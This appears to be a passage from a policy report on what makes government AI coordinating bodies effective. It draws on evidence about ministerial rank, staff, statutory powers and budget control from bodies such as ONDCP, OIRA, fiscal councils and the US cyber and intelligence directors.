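- The range of coordination instruments, which he measured with a list of 28 in ten categories. Managers who reported more instruments rated coordination higher.
- Structural specialisation, meaning the number of separate service units and the share of 22 tasks that semi-independent agencies carried out. He found no significant link with the ratings.
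- Task interdependence, meaning how far services need one another. He estimated it from the number of services with which a manager coordinated at least monthly. Managers with more such contacts gave higher ratings.

The result on specialisation surprised Kårtvedt, because theorists have long assumed that dividing an organisation into more units makes coordination harder. It gives governments one more reason to hesitate before merging ministries or regulators to deal with AI. It does not prove that structure is irrelevant, because the units in a municipality all answer to the same chief administrator and are usually close to one another in the hierarchy, while rival ministries under a coalition government are further apart. Kårtvedt warns against applying the results to more politically sensitive work, such as national policymaking and regulation.

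The finding on instruments is encouraging but open to doubt. The same managers reported both the instruments and the quality of coordination, so an enthusiastic manager might have noticed more instruments and given higher marks. To limit this bias, Kårtvedt asked for the ratings first, placed 30 other items between the two questions and counted only whether a municipality used an instrument, not how much. He could not remove the bias entirely, and a single survey cannot show whether the instruments or the better coordination came first. Monthly contact is also an awkward measure of how much services need each other, because contact is itself a form of coordination.

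Only about 5% of the variation in the ratings was between municipalities. The other 95% was between managers in the same municipality, who apparently had very different experiences of the same government or judged it by different standards. If the same holds for ministries, and two or three officials are asked whether a national AI body works well, their answers will depend more on who was asked than on how well the body works.

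Kårtvedt did not test dedicated staff or budgets. His closest measure of rank was the number of administrative levels between a manager and the chief administrator, which he used only as a statistical control.

His findings fit reasonably well with earlier work by Tom Christensen and Per Lægreid on perceived coordination quality in Norway's central government. As Kårtvedt summarises it, they found that systems for sharing information or reporting results were associated with better coordination. A six-country study of crisis management that both men worked on found that culture affected officials' perceptions more than formal structure did. Culture here plausibly includes trust and habits of cooperation, which a new AI body cannot acquire by statute.

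### How often do researchers measure outcomes?

The COCOPS researchers also collected 22 case studies of new coordination practices in 11 countries, from electronic patient records in Lombardy to a Dutch programme for urgent regional projects. Each case's writers judged its effects at several stages. Fourteen practices had at least some positive effect on inputs and processes, such as expertise or joint working, and thirteen had some on outputs and activities. Only six had any positive effect on outcomes or on society, and that effect was clear in just one.

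The decline does not necessarily mean that the other practices failed. Many were new, and other reforms were happening at the same time, so the effects of coordination often could not be isolated. Lægreid and colleagues call knowledge of performance "patchy" and note that hard facts are missing. They also cite public management scholar Christopher Pollitt's earlier conclusion that researchers know far more about how governments reorganise than about what reorganising achieves.

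The case studies contain some of the most direct comments on resources in this literature. Lægreid and colleagues conclude that many coordinating arrangements lack authority, resources and strong means of steering others, citing Norway's arrangements for internal security. They consider money and people critical, and note that EU funds were essential to some projects, including the development of Estonia's top civil service. It is plausible that resources matter this much, but the sample cannot test it, because the research teams chose cases that interested them and did not match well-resourced bodies with similar bodies that lacked resources. People who run a struggling project also tend to blame a shortage of money, whether or not more would have saved it.

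The researchers counted a Hungarian working group among the successes because it quickly got many harsh austerity measures through. This does not show whether Hungarians were better off.

### Bodies that press other agencies from outside

Comparisons of human rights institutions bear more directly on legal powers. These national bodies typically investigate complaints and advise governments on human rights. The United Nations has promoted them since 1993, and they now exist in almost 120 countries. Using statistics and case studies, Linos and Pegram (2017), in *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*, found that formal institutional safeguards "contribute greatly" to their effectiveness, even under authoritarian governments and during regime changes. A mandate to handle complaints was particularly useful because it helped institutions build broad support.

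This is the strongest comparative evidence for statutory footing, though the selection effect could still explain part of it. Governments that respect human rights may be more willing both to grant safeguards and to listen to the institution. That explanation is less complete because the pattern also held in authoritarian states, where goodwill is scarcer, and because many governments followed a UN template, the Paris Principles, so domestic concern was not the only influence on their safeguards.

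The effectiveness of national human rights institutions is also hard to measure. A network of these institutions grades its members on how well they comply with the Paris Principles, which call for a legal mandate and adequate funding. Those that receive an "A" may speak in the UN Human Rights Council. A high grade may therefore partly reward the safeguards whose effect a researcher wants to test. Reviewers also look beyond formal safeguards, however. In 2015 they called the Palestinian institution effective despite their concern that it lacked primary legislation.

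Formal safeguards do not always protect a body's staff and budget. Linos and Pegram cite a 2012 newspaper report that Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, a statutory body, had lost half its workforce. An AI body with a statute but no secure budget could face similar cuts.

A human rights institution often has to criticise the government in public, so it needs distance from ministers, while a coordinating body needs their trust and access to their plans. The finding on complaints may therefore apply to coordinating bodies better than the finding on independence. An AI body that received incident reports from companies, public agencies and citizens would learn things that ministries had not told it. It would also have supporters outside government who would notice if a minister tried to close it.

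Women's policy agencies are closer to coordinating bodies, because they try to change what other ministries do across many subjects. They range from full ministries to temporary councils, and governments have set them up by statute, executive decree or internal rules. McBride and Mazur (2012) argue in *Gender Machineries Worldwide* that effective agencies take no single form. They report that some observers expect effective agencies to be statutory, centralised, complex and well funded, so that they can survive a change of leadership.

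That is a useful caution against copying one country's model, but it does not show that rank and resources make no difference. Several forms could work, and each might still work better with more staff. Researchers in this field also disagree about what the agencies should achieve and how to measure success. One cross-national project, which Mazur described in a paper for the UN, examined whether agencies in Western democracies promote women's representation and participation, a more demanding test than whether an agency has a minister and a budget. Women's policy agencies also often have the support of an organised movement, which few AI bodies can count on.

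None of the studies in the table varied a coordinating body's rank, staff or budget while holding the others constant, so they cannot show which of these a government should provide first.

| Study | What it compares | Measure of success | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable Governance Indicators, expertise indicator | 41 OECD and EU countries | Assessors' scores for the central office's ability to evaluate bills | Offices of very different sizes score 8 or 9 | The scores partly measure resources |
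| Lægreid and colleagues, survey | 4,780 executives in ten countries | Officials' opinions | 49% rate coordination across policy fields as poor; most refer disputes upwards | Low response in some countries; cause and effect unclear |
| Lægreid and colleagues, case studies | 22 practices in 11 countries | Judgements by the case authors | Positive effects on processes far more often than on outcomes | Researchers chose the cases; no matched comparison |
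| Kårtvedt | 1,417 managers in 259 Norwegian municipalities | Managers' ratings of cooperation | More instruments go with higher ratings; specialisation shows no link | One survey at one time; local services under a single hierarchy |
| Linos and Pegram | National human rights institutions | Effectiveness, studied through statistics and cases | Formal safeguards and complaint handling help | Willing governments may grant more safeguards; the bodies are watchdogs |
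| McBride and Mazur | Government bodies for gender equality worldwide | No agreed measure in the field | No single form is the answer | Does not isolate the effect of rank or money |

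## Does ministerial rank help?

A president or prime minister can give an AI coordinator cabinet rank by announcing it, without hiring anyone or asking the legislature for money. Rank is therefore the cheapest of the five endowments and the easiest to grant for show. The cross-country comparisons do not isolate the effect of rank, so the best evidence comes from a few bodies that had high rank but lacked staff, legal powers or both.

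### What a title can and cannot do

Ministers tend to send a deputy to a meeting that a deputy chairs. A coordinator with a minister's standing can expect other ministers to attend in person, or at least to return a call, so the people at the meeting can commit their ministries. Access to the head of government also helps, since a coordinator who sees the prime minister every week can get a ruling when two ministers disagree.

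Working for the head of government may also make a coordinator look neutral. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Just-Cut Team Offers Clinton Some Advice On Drug Policy*, Digger Phelps, a basketball coach who had worked in the White House drug policy office, said people were impressed when he told them where he worked. He thought they would be suspicious if the Justice Department ran drug policy, and would ask for money if a health agency did.

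The main argument against relying on rank is that the coordinator's authority belongs to the president. Ministers soon notice when a president loses interest in a subject, and the coordinator then has much less influence over them. A coordinator also needs more than rank to judge whether a ministry has budgeted enough for testing AI models, or whether the tests were any good. Cabinet colleagues may also see a coordinator who joins them as another rival.

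Formal rank does not always determine access to the president. An adviser without a cabinet seat may see the president every day, while some cabinet members wait weeks for a meeting.

### Budget certification before cabinet rank

Congress created the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) in the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1988 and placed it in the Executive Office of the President. The Senate must confirm its director, usually called the "drug czar". According to *Drug Control* (Wray, 1993), a GAO official's testimony to Congress, the act required ONDCP to write a national strategy every year, combine the drug budgets of all the agencies involved, oversee their work and report on the results, which meant coordinating about 50 federal agencies or programmes. In 1993, federal drug control funding was about $12.2 billion, nearly all of it held by those agencies, while ONDCP's operating budget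 was $17.5 million.

The act gave the director one unusual power over that money, called budget certification. Programme managers, agency heads and department heads must each send their drug budgets to ONDCP when they send them to their own superiors, and before the budgets go to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. The director then states in writing whether each budget is adequate to carry out the national strategy. If a budget is inadequate, he must recommend an initiative or a sum that would make it adequate, and the department is supposed to comply before submitting its budget to OMB.

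The US Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) could often get departments to raise their budget requests by threatening not to certify them. In 1991 it sent five departments letters, marked "draft", that declared their budgets inadequate. All five raised their requests, by $105.3 million in total, and ONDCP then certified them. The same year it formally refused to certify the budget of the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, and the Treasury added almost $15 million and 100 posts for drug investigations.

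The director was not yet in the cabinet when this happened. The letters worked because a statute backed them, and perhaps because no department wanted to look soft on drugs. But the gains were modest, at $105.3 million, or less than 1% of federal drug spending.

Certification also favors higher spending, because a director who may only ask whether a budget is adequate can push it up but has little means of pushing it down. ONDCP's budget director told GAO that law enforcement and other agencies working to reduce the drug supply often requested more than enough money, so the power was of little use for moving money from policing to treatment. An AI coordinator with the same power could press a health ministry to pay for model testing, but could not stop it from buying an unsafe product.

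The process also depended on staff. The act called for reviews of hundreds of programme budgets, but ONDCP, which had 120 employees in October 1992, said it had too few people to do them. It mostly limited its reviews to the budgets of agencies and departments.

### Cabinet rank with 25 staff

In February 1993 President Clinton decided to make the drug czar a cabinet officer, and at about the same time planned to dismiss most of the czar's staff. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported a cut from 146 employees to 25. GAO, which counted full-time equivalent posts, gave the starting figure as 112, so the higher number may include people on loan from other agencies. The proposed operating budget fell by two-thirds, to $5.8 million.

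This is close to the experiment a researcher would want, because the office's rank rose sharply while its staff collapsed. Clinton defended the change in remarks that the White House (1993) published in July, saying the office would no longer be "consigned just to being a bully pulpit" and would work closely with the cabinet agencies. A senior person with a small team might persuade departments that a larger office had only annoyed.

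GAO's audit gives that argument some support. Auditors heard complaints about conflict with ONDCP in 24 of 28 interviews at the education, justice and health departments. ONDCP had given agencies about 400 objectives and wanted written reports or meetings on each. Officials called some of this "micromanagement". Defense Department officials had no such complaints, but their department had been sending ONDCP its drug budget too late for ONDCP to interfere much. The lack of complaints may therefore only reflect how little coordination there was.

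GAO warned that with fewer people ONDCP would have to rely more on the agencies, and that its relations with several of them were already strained. ONDCP officials expected to concentrate on broad budget issues from then on.

Critics quoted in Time's *Upper, Downer* called the new cabinet status hollow. According to the Los Angeles Times, Clinton had barely mentioned drugs as president before he announced his choice of director, the former police chief Lee Brown, in late April.

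Congress strengthened the director's influence over other agencies' funds and personnel in 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *War on Drugs* (2009). Brown therefore had more formal rank and authority than his predecessors. When he announced his departure in December 1995, he said his greatest disappointment was that Congress had not provided all the money the administration wanted for treatment and prevention (Los Angeles Times' *GOP Cuts Hurt War on Drugs, White House Official Says* (1995)). This is only weak evidence that rank doesn't help, because a cabinet seat brings no votes in a Congress controlled by the other party.

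Clinton's own reversal is stronger evidence. In early 1996 he chose Barry McCaffrey, a general, as the next director and asked Congress for $3.4 million to expand the staff from 25 to 150. "The general wants some troops to command," a White House official told the *Washington Post*, as quoted in *New Drug Czar Sworn In; Clinton Proposes Massive Expansion Of White House* (1996) by NORML, a group that campaigns to legalise marijuana. The office already had cabinet status, but McCaffrey evidently did not think that was enough.

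Politics probably also played a part. Clinton faced an election that November. The record on govinfo shows that a senator who wanted a larger budget for ONDCP was telling colleagues that the president had downgraded the war on drugs. GAO had finished its audit work in July 1993, too early to compare results before and after the cut.

### What the rebuilt office could win

By 1997 ONDCP had cabinet rank, a larger staff and its statutory powers. GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) followed four agencies through the 1997 process for certifying their fiscal year 1999 budgets.

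| Agency | Summer request | Autumn request | ONDCP's decision | President's request to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Enforcement Administration | About $1.4 billion | About $1.3 billion | Certified | About $1.25 billion |
| Customs Service | $844 million | $773 million | Certified | About $673 million |
| Federal agency for substance abuse and mental health | About $1.65 billion | About $1.4 billion, later raised by $192 million | Certified after the increase | About $1.36 billion |
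| Department of Defense | None required | $809 million | Refused | $883 million |

McCaffrey's rank got him meetings about the budgets with the attorney general and the treasury, health and defence secretaries. The results were mixed. Two agencies lowered their requests between summer and autumn, and ONDCP certified the lower requests anyway because it judged that the agencies' main programmes still had enough money. GAO concluded that certification had not increased the proposed budgets of three of the four agencies.

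The dispute with the Defense Department shows how the power worked against a strong opponent. McCaffrey asked for $141 million more for four programmes, including operations in the Andes and Mexico. The defence secretary replied that the sum was excessive and that he lacked legal authority for some of the work. McCaffrey refused to certify the budget, wrote to senior administration and congressional officials, and appealed to OMB. In December the department accepted about $75 million for three of the programmes, roughly half what McCaffrey had asked for.

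The act required departments to comply with his recommendations, but in practice he needed the support of OMB and the president, which he did not always get. When he appealed for another $160.4 million for the Customs Service, OMB added $29 million for border security but still reduced the agency's total. The president did approve an extra $100 million for drug control, to be divided among agencies as ONDCP recommended.

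Two-thirds of the new staff had quit since McCaffrey took over in 1996, according to a GAO report cited by Salon (2000), so the office must have lost much of what its people had learned about other agencies' budgets. GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* records that in 2011 some agencies still complained that the office's budget guidance and reviews reached them too late to affect their first drafts. By then, Congress was keeping the office open through annual spending laws because its statute had lapsed in September 2010.

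None of this shows whether the country's drug problem shrank as a result. In 1993 GAO found that casual drug use had declined but heavy use had not, and it could not tell which programmes had contributed. ONDCP had also reported a fall in frequent cocaine use based on survey figures that were not statistically significant, and GAO called its statements misleading. An AI coordinator who reports on the success of the government's own safety policy would also be tempted to overstate it, so it would be sensible to let someone else publish the incident figures.

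### Tom Ridge and the limits of access

Tom Ridge had very good access to the president but little else. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush asked him to coordinate the country's protection against terrorism. *Homeland Security Office* (Lee, 2002) describes Ridge, then governor of Pennsylvania, as a close friend and political ally of the president. An executive order of 8 October established the Office of Homeland Security, headed by Ridge, and a Homeland Security Council that included the president, the vice president and several cabinet secretaries.

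The order gave Ridge a broad task but little power to compel anyone. He could advise on other departments' budgets but could not block or move their money, and his office had no basis in statute. The office's purpose was also unclear at first, because the White House had announced it in September without publishing a charter (Congressional Research Service, 2004).

Ridge said that his closeness to the president gave him all the authority he needed. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2004) reports that some people doubted this and wanted to give the office a statutory mandate and more explicit responsibilities. Congress also had its own interest in the matter, because Ridge, a presidential adviser whom the Senate had not confirmed, declined in 2002 to testify formally about the domestic security budget. Members who had to approve billions of dollars could not question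 the person who was supposed to coordinate the spending.

Bush at first defended the arrangement, then proposed a full department in June 2002. Congress passed the Homeland Security Act that November, and Ridge became the first secretary. He now had a statute, a large budget and direct command of the agencies that moved into the department. He still had to coordinate with everyone outside it, and the passport announcement that surprised the State Department came from the new department. The reorganisation was also a heavy burden.

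The episode is weaker evidence against access than it may seem, because the office operated for little more than a year, in an emergency, and Congress replaced it before anyone could measure its results. It does show that access to a president may satisfy the executive but not the legislature. An AI coordinator who needs new laws or large sums will have to answer to both branches, and an adviser who cannot be questioned in public is poorly placed to ask for such laws or money.

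### When donors required a high-level council

Many governments set up high-ranking bodies on AIDS because foreign donors required them. The donors wanted a response that involved schools, armies and employers as well as hospitals. Many countries adopted the same model, a national AIDS commission or council. International Health Policies describes it as a high-level governing body, with members from many groups, that was expected to lead and coordinate the national response.

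Putzel (2004), in *The global fight against AIDS*, says developing countries had to set up a stand-alone commission to receive money for AIDS programmes, and calls this an "organizational template". The World Bank applied the condition in its Multi-Country AIDS Program for Africa, whose first two projects were approved in 2000. By mid-2004 the programme had committed $1 billion to more than two dozen countries, most of which had shown little interest during the 1990s in borrowing to fight AIDS.

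Even a government that cared little about AIDS therefore had a financial reason to create a high-ranking body, so the selection effect should be weaker here than in most comparisons. Some selection remains because governments still chose whether to apply. The grant condition may also have introduced the opposite bias, since a minister who sets up a commission to qualify for a grant has little reason to listen to it afterwards. A poor result could therefore reflect the minister's lack of interest rather than a problem with high-ranking bodies themselves.

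The World Bank's *Committing to Results* (2005), written by an evaluation unit that reports directly to the Bank's board, found that the programme appeared to have strengthened political commitment and had brought in many more ministries and private groups. The programme also got money to projects somewhat faster than ordinary health projects did in the same countries.

The evaluators were less confident about what the money would achieve. They warned that the methods used to mobilise political support might not suit carrying out projects efficiently. Most national AIDS strategies did not set priorities or estimate costs. Ministries and community groups were taking on work they had little capacity or expertise to do, which risked drawing scarce people away from organisations that could use them better. None of the African projects had closed, so these concerns were about design and early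 practice, and the evaluators said it was too soon to judge effectiveness.

Firmer evidence came from 18 completed projects around the world. Commitment from top leaders was "necessary—but not sufficient" for results, and the capacity of the health ministry was critical. Earlier projects had usually strengthened institutions linked to senior units inside that ministry, whereas the later template placed the commission outside it.

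Putzel is more critical. He argues, especially from evidence in Uganda, Senegal and Malawi, that the commissions had not worked well and may have helped to weaken health sectors already struggling with the epidemic. He also disputes the World Bank's claim that the model came from successful experience. The harm he describes is plausible, although three countries are too few to settle the matter and AIDS itself was overwhelming hospitals at the time. A separate commission competes with the health ministry for leadership and donor money, and where experienced managers are few, it may well take them from the ministry.

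Many commissions were also poorly connected to the rest of government. In spring 2004, UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on AIDS, found that in 44% of the African countries surveyed, the commission had no formal link to the national poverty reduction strategy, which guided much of a poor country's development spending. Even a high-ranking commission could therefore have no part in the main plan for public money.

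The closest equivalent of the health ministry in AI policy is the AI safety institute, or whichever ministry employs the people who can test models. If a government creates a high-ranking AI council and staffs it with the institute's best evaluators, attendance at meetings could improve while the quality of testing declines.

### Where rank earns its keep

ONDCP's dispute with the health department over drug statistics contrasts with McCaffrey's dispute with the Defense Department. In April 1990, ONDCP set up a committee of high-level officials from several departments to improve the data. GAO found that the committee met four times, the last in October of that year. Its working groups drew up plans, but ONDCP did not respond to them. In May 1992, staff from just ONDCP and the health department began meeting monthly. Officials on both sides told GAO that this group had solved many of their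 data-sharing problems.

The smaller group had an easier task because it involved two parties instead of many, and the officials were judging their own work. Still, the seniority of the first committee's members did not help once they stopped meeting. The dispute was about survey methods and deadlines, which people who understood the data could settle themselves.

McCaffrey's dispute with the Defense Department was different because two senior officials wanted to spend the same money differently, and more discussion between experts would probably not have settled that. His staff had narrowed the disagreement to four programmes and priced each one, the budget calendar required a decision by the end of the year, and he could appeal to people with authority over the defence secretary. His rank helped because these conditions were in place. Without the analysis, he could only have complained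 in general terms that the department was spending too little, and the department could have waited if there had been no deadline.

For an AI coordinator, this suggests using rank only for conflicts that staff cannot resolve, such as whether to suspend a product that one ministry depends on and another considers dangerous. A government could also make the coordinator less dependent on personal favour. Cabinet rules might, for example, let the coordinator refer a dispute to the prime minister with a short written analysis, and require the prime minister to decide within five days. That would give a coordinator of modest rank some of the leverage of a senior minister. The prime minister could still ignore the rule, but would do so knowingly, having received the analysis.

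## Do dedicated staff and control over money help?

A prime minister who has five days to settle a dispute needs staff to write a good analysis of it. The cuts at the drug czar's office did not make clear how much such staff matter. Researchers have learned more from another White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), because it has handled thousands of similar cases and the length of each one is on record.

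### A review office with about fifty people

OIRA, part of the president's budget office, sends important draft rules to other agencies for comment, checks whether each rule fits the president's policy, and examines the estimate of its costs and benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service. Agencies generally need its approval before they go ahead with a rule. Because it consults other agencies, OIRA resembles an AI coordinating body more closely than most of the offices researchers have been able to measure.

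OIRA is small for the work it does. Its staff peaked at the equivalent of 90 full-time employees in fiscal year 1981 and reached a low of 43 in 2015. In 2023 it had 55 and spent $15 million. Its review of a draft rule should take no more than 90 days, with some room for extensions, and ACUS put the average at 50 days for 1994 to 2011. OIRA also decides whether agencies may send forms and surveys to the public, and more than 1,000 of those requests can be waiting at once.

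*Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) used survival analysis to study what made OIRA's reviews of more than 22,000 regulations longer or shorter. Politics mattered, but reviews also took longer when OIRA was understaffed and overworked.

They also found that a president had more trouble hurrying priority rules through when OIRA's capacity was low. OIRA works for the president, so it has about as much rank behind it as an office can get, but a shortage of people still limited what the president could get from it. Suppose a president wants a rule on AI agents cleared in two weeks, and the one analyst who understands the subject is already reviewing a dozen other drafts. The president can tell her to put those aside, but she still has to read the rule and the comments that six agencies send back.

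The study avoids part of the selection effect because it follows one office over time instead of comparing countries that care about a subject with countries that don't. But a president with little interest in reviewing rules might both let the staff shrink and leave draft rules waiting, and that lack of interest would then explain both.

Speed is also an awkward measure of success. *The Consequences of Midnight Regulations and Other Surges in Regulatory Activity* reports what looks like the opposite result. Agencies submit nearly twice as many economically significant rules when an administration is about to end, and reviews then get shorter, probably because of political pressure to approve the rules before it does. Each additional rule of this kind cuts the average review by about two-thirds of a day.

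The two results may be consistent. In ordinary times, an overloaded office makes agencies wait, and in the last months of a presidency it probably lets things through with less scrutiny. An AI body that reviewed ministries' plans to deploy new models could fail either way. A minister would complain about a delay, but might not notice a hasty review until something went wrong. Anyone who judges such a body by its average turnaround should also check how often its reviews changed a plan.

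OIRA's staff also mattered over the longer term. President Reagan's 1981 executive order gave the office the power to review rules. *Beyond Structure and Process*, a history based on archival documents, gives that order less weight than the decade of experiments before it and Reagan's continued investment afterwards. Over those years regulatory review acquired capable staff, a more complex organisation, leverage over agencies and a reputation. A new AI office would also need time to build a reputation, whatever powers its founding order gave it.

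But staff need a superior who wants their work. Legal Planet's *The Decline and Fall of the “Regulatory Czar”* (2026), a critical commentary, argues that OIRA has become a minor part of the budget office because the second Trump administration has stopped quantifying the benefits of regulation. Yet the president had just expanded OIRA's formal powers by extending its reviews to independent commissions.

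### Can a powerful superior make up for weak staff?

OIRA is a single, unusual office, but Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, asked a similar question about the agencies that write the rules. Bednar thought that American lawyers and political scientists, in decades of argument about how firmly a president controls these agencies, had neglected the simpler question of whether the agencies have enough good people to do what a president asks.

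He used federal personnel records to score each agency on the size, expertise and experience of its policymaking workforce. He then followed 5,161 rules that 152 agencies proposed during the first terms of George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Agencies finished about 64% of the rules before the term ended.

To limit the selection effect, Bednar measured each agency's capacity before the new president took office, so the measure excludes staff added because of that president's enthusiasm for the agency's work. He also left out routine rules and those inherited from the previous administration, and repeated the analysis on agencies whose subjects the president had publicly made a priority. These steps don't remove the effect entirely, because an agency's capacity partly reflects what earlier presidents and Congresses wanted.

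At any given moment, a high-capacity agency (one standard deviation above average) was 57% more likely than an average agency to complete a rule that was still open, and a low-capacity agency (one standard deviation below) was about 26% less likely. These figures compare rates of completion, not shares of rules completed. If an average agency finished six of every hundred open rules in a month, a high-capacity agency would finish between nine and ten, and a low-capacity agency between four and five.

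Bednar also tested whether presidential control could substitute for capacity. He measured control by how far the law insulated an agency's leaders from the president and how close the agency's political leanings were to the president's. High-capacity agencies made rules faster when the president had more control over them, but control made little difference in low-capacity agencies. Bednar concludes that, for presidents, an agency without capacity is a bigger problem than one they don't control.

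The evidence that capable staff help is stronger than the evidence that control is useless without them. The second result was clear when Bednar analysed all the rules together, but it largely faded when he looked only at ordinary executive agencies or only at priority subjects. The estimated effect of capacity was also smaller among executive agencies, though still positive.

Some finished rules are still flawed. The Trump administration completed the largest share of its rules, 68%, but then lost many of them in court. Bednar also mentions an Environmental Protection Agency rule based on a faulty formula, which implied that a person could safely eat 4.4 pounds of hazardous residue a day. Staff with the right training might have caught the error. An AI office could make a similar mistake about the results of a model test, and its minister would be unlikely to notice.

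Bednar argues that as presidents tighten their control over an agency, the agency may find it harder to recruit experienced experts. For coordinating bodies, this is a warning about hiring. If a prime minister fills an AI office with loyal political staff, they will call ministers on his behalf, but they may not be able to tell whether the security ministry's account of a breach makes sense.

Coordinating ministries differs from writing rules because a coordinator depends on people who work for somebody else, while an agency can finish a rule mostly by its own efforts. The finding applies best to the work the two jobs share, such as drafting, checking evidence and replying to objections.

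### Fiscal councils

A fiscal council is a nonpartisan public body that checks the government's budget forecasts and comments on them publicly. The US Congressional Budget Office and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility are examples. The International Monetary Fund keeps a dataset on these councils, and its *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025) counts 54 of them.

Fiscal councils are useful for this question because part of their work has a measurable result. A government forecasts its budget balance for the next year, and the size of its error is known two years later. In *Independent Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018) compared forecasts that 27 EU countries had submitted under the rules of the monetary union, each made the year before the budget year, with estimates made the year after it. If a government expected a surplus of 1% of GDP and ran a deficit of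 1%, the error was two percentage points.

In simplified form, their model of the size of the errors was:

error = country effect + year effect + α × strength of budget rules + β × council exists + other factors

The country effect accounts for whatever stays the same about a country, such as a long tradition of careful budgeting, and the year effect for shocks that hit every country, such as the 2008 financial crisis. The coefficient β then measures the change that goes with having a council.

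For the budget balance, excluding interest payments, having a council was associated with errors roughly one percentage point of GDP smaller (β ≈ −1.1), or about two-thirds of the average error in the sample. This estimate is large but imprecise. It was significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of more than two points to about zero. Beetsma and colleagues found no clear improvement in the accuracy of economic growth forecasts.

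They offer a sensible explanation for the difference. Banks and international bodies also forecast growth, so it is easy to spot a government whose forecast strays too far from theirs. Few outsiders have the information to forecast the budget, so a council breaks the government's near monopoly on those forecasts. By the same logic, an AI body's technical staff would add most where a single ministry or developer holds the evidence, such as the logs from a security breach, and less where universities and journalists can already test a public model.

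Countries with stronger budget rules also tended to make more optimistic forecasts of their budget balance. Governments may have done this to look as if they would comply. Ministries that stood to lose money for missing an AI safety target would have the same temptation.

None of this isolates the effect of staff. Beetsma and colleagues tested particular features of councils, such as legal independence or a protected budget, instead of just whether a council existed, but could not identify which features mattered. They note that some of the newer councils seem to lack enough money and people, but the sample was too small to show how that affected them. Estimating the cost of government measures takes a lot of staff, and fewer councils did it than did general analysis.

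The IMF had earlier sounded more confident about design. *The Functions and Impact of Fiscal Councils* (Debrun, Kinda and colleagues, 2013) listed the main features of effective councils as independence from politics, a role in forecasting, a strong presence in public debate and a formal task of monitoring budget rules. In an IMF article (2015), Kinda said that forecasts were more accurate and less biased in countries whose councils had these features. The list does not include staffing, although a council with three employees would struggle to do most of what it describes. Better data may not settle the matter soon, because the IMF's records mostly describe what the law provides. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, who document the 2024 version, say it covers resources and staffing but does not show how far countries follow the legal arrangements in practice.

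Many of the European councils exist because EU law called for independent monitoring after the debt crisis, so government enthusiasm explains their existence less well than it does for most bodies. This makes the comparison more informative and helps explain why some of them are so small.

A council is only partly comparable to a coordinating body. It does its job by disagreeing with the finance ministry in public. It needs access to data but not the ministry's goodwill, and it never has to get several departments to accept a plan. If an AI coordinator published every disagreement, departments would soon stop telling the coordinator about them.

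Some governments must also explain why they reject a council's view. A similar duty to publish a reply would suit an AI safety institute's warnings, but Beetsma and colleagues describe the experience as mixed and the influence as unclear. There is no good evidence yet that such a duty changes many decisions.

### Two offices that had a statute before they had people

In May 2018 the White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator, which President Obama had created without a statute. Members of Congress who disagreed with the decision wanted a post that a national security adviser could not remove in a reorganisation. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose director must be confirmed by the Senate.

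The act allowed the office up to 75 staff but, as an authorisation act, did not provide money to hire them. The first director, Chris Inglis, was confirmed in June 2021, but his office had no regular appropriation until that November, when the infrastructure act gave it $21 million. For several months he therefore had a statutory position in the White House but hardly any staff. An interagency council might have found it even harder to cover a funding gap like this, because of the restrictions on sharing the costs of such groups.

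The office could hire once it had money. In 2023 it published a national cybersecurity strategy, followed by a plan that gave individual agencies tasks and deadlines. Staff have to draft such a plan, negotiate each task with the agency concerned and check later whether the agency did it. Nobody knows what Inglis would have managed with a staff of five, so the order of events only suggests that money and staff helped, but it fits what Bolton and colleagues found at OIRA.

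Congress established the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by statute in December 2022, after COVID-19 had shown how poorly federal agencies could coordinate. The White House opened it the following summer. The office had a director and a small staff under President Biden, but by the middle of 2025, under President Trump, it had almost no staff. The administration could leave it nearly empty without Congress repealing the law.

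Legislators can help a little, though they cannot force a president to listen to the office. They can give it its own line in the budget, require the president to name a director by a fixed date, and ask auditors to report each year on how many people work there.

### Paying your own staff and moving other people's money

The $21 million was the cyber director's own budget. His authority over other agencies' budgets is weak, since he only reviews their proposed cybersecurity budgets and advises whether they are consistent with national policy. This is a weaker power than drug budget certification, because a director could refuse to certify a drug budget.

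Congress went further with the intelligence agencies. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that nobody was in charge of all the agencies, and the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the Director of National Intelligence in response. Control over money was the hardest question because several of the largest agencies, including the National Security Agency, belong to the Defense Department, and the department's supporters in Congress did not want an outsider to run them.

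The compromise gave the director more power at the start of the budget process than at the end. The director develops and determines the combined budget proposal for the National Intelligence Program, which covers intelligence that serves the whole government. For intelligence programmes that mainly serve the armed forces, the defence secretary decides and the director only takes part.

Once Congress has approved the money, the act lets the director move some of it between agencies, but only to fund an intelligence activity of higher priority. He needs the approval of the president's budget office and must consult the departments affected. Unless the department head consents, the total he takes from a department or agency in a year must be under $150 million and also under 5% of its money in the national programme, and he may not end an equipment-buying programme.

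Which of the two ceilings limits the director depends on how much money the agency has in the programme. For an agency with $1 billion, the limit is 5%, or $50 million. At $3 billion, both ceilings equal $150 million. For an agency with $10 billion, 5% would be $500 million, but the fixed ceiling limits the director to $150 million, or 1.5%. Above $3 billion, the share he can move without the agency's consent shrinks as the agency grows, although large agencies are usually the ones that most need pressure to change.

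The size of the transfers may understate the director's power, because a department that knows he writes the next budget proposal could give way over this year's money without a formal transfer. Departments similarly raised their drug budgets when they received a letter marked "draft". But the 2004 act also requires the president to carry it out in a way that respects the legal responsibilities of department heads, which gives a reluctant secretary grounds to object. The director can probably influence where new money goes more easily than he can take away money that departments already have.

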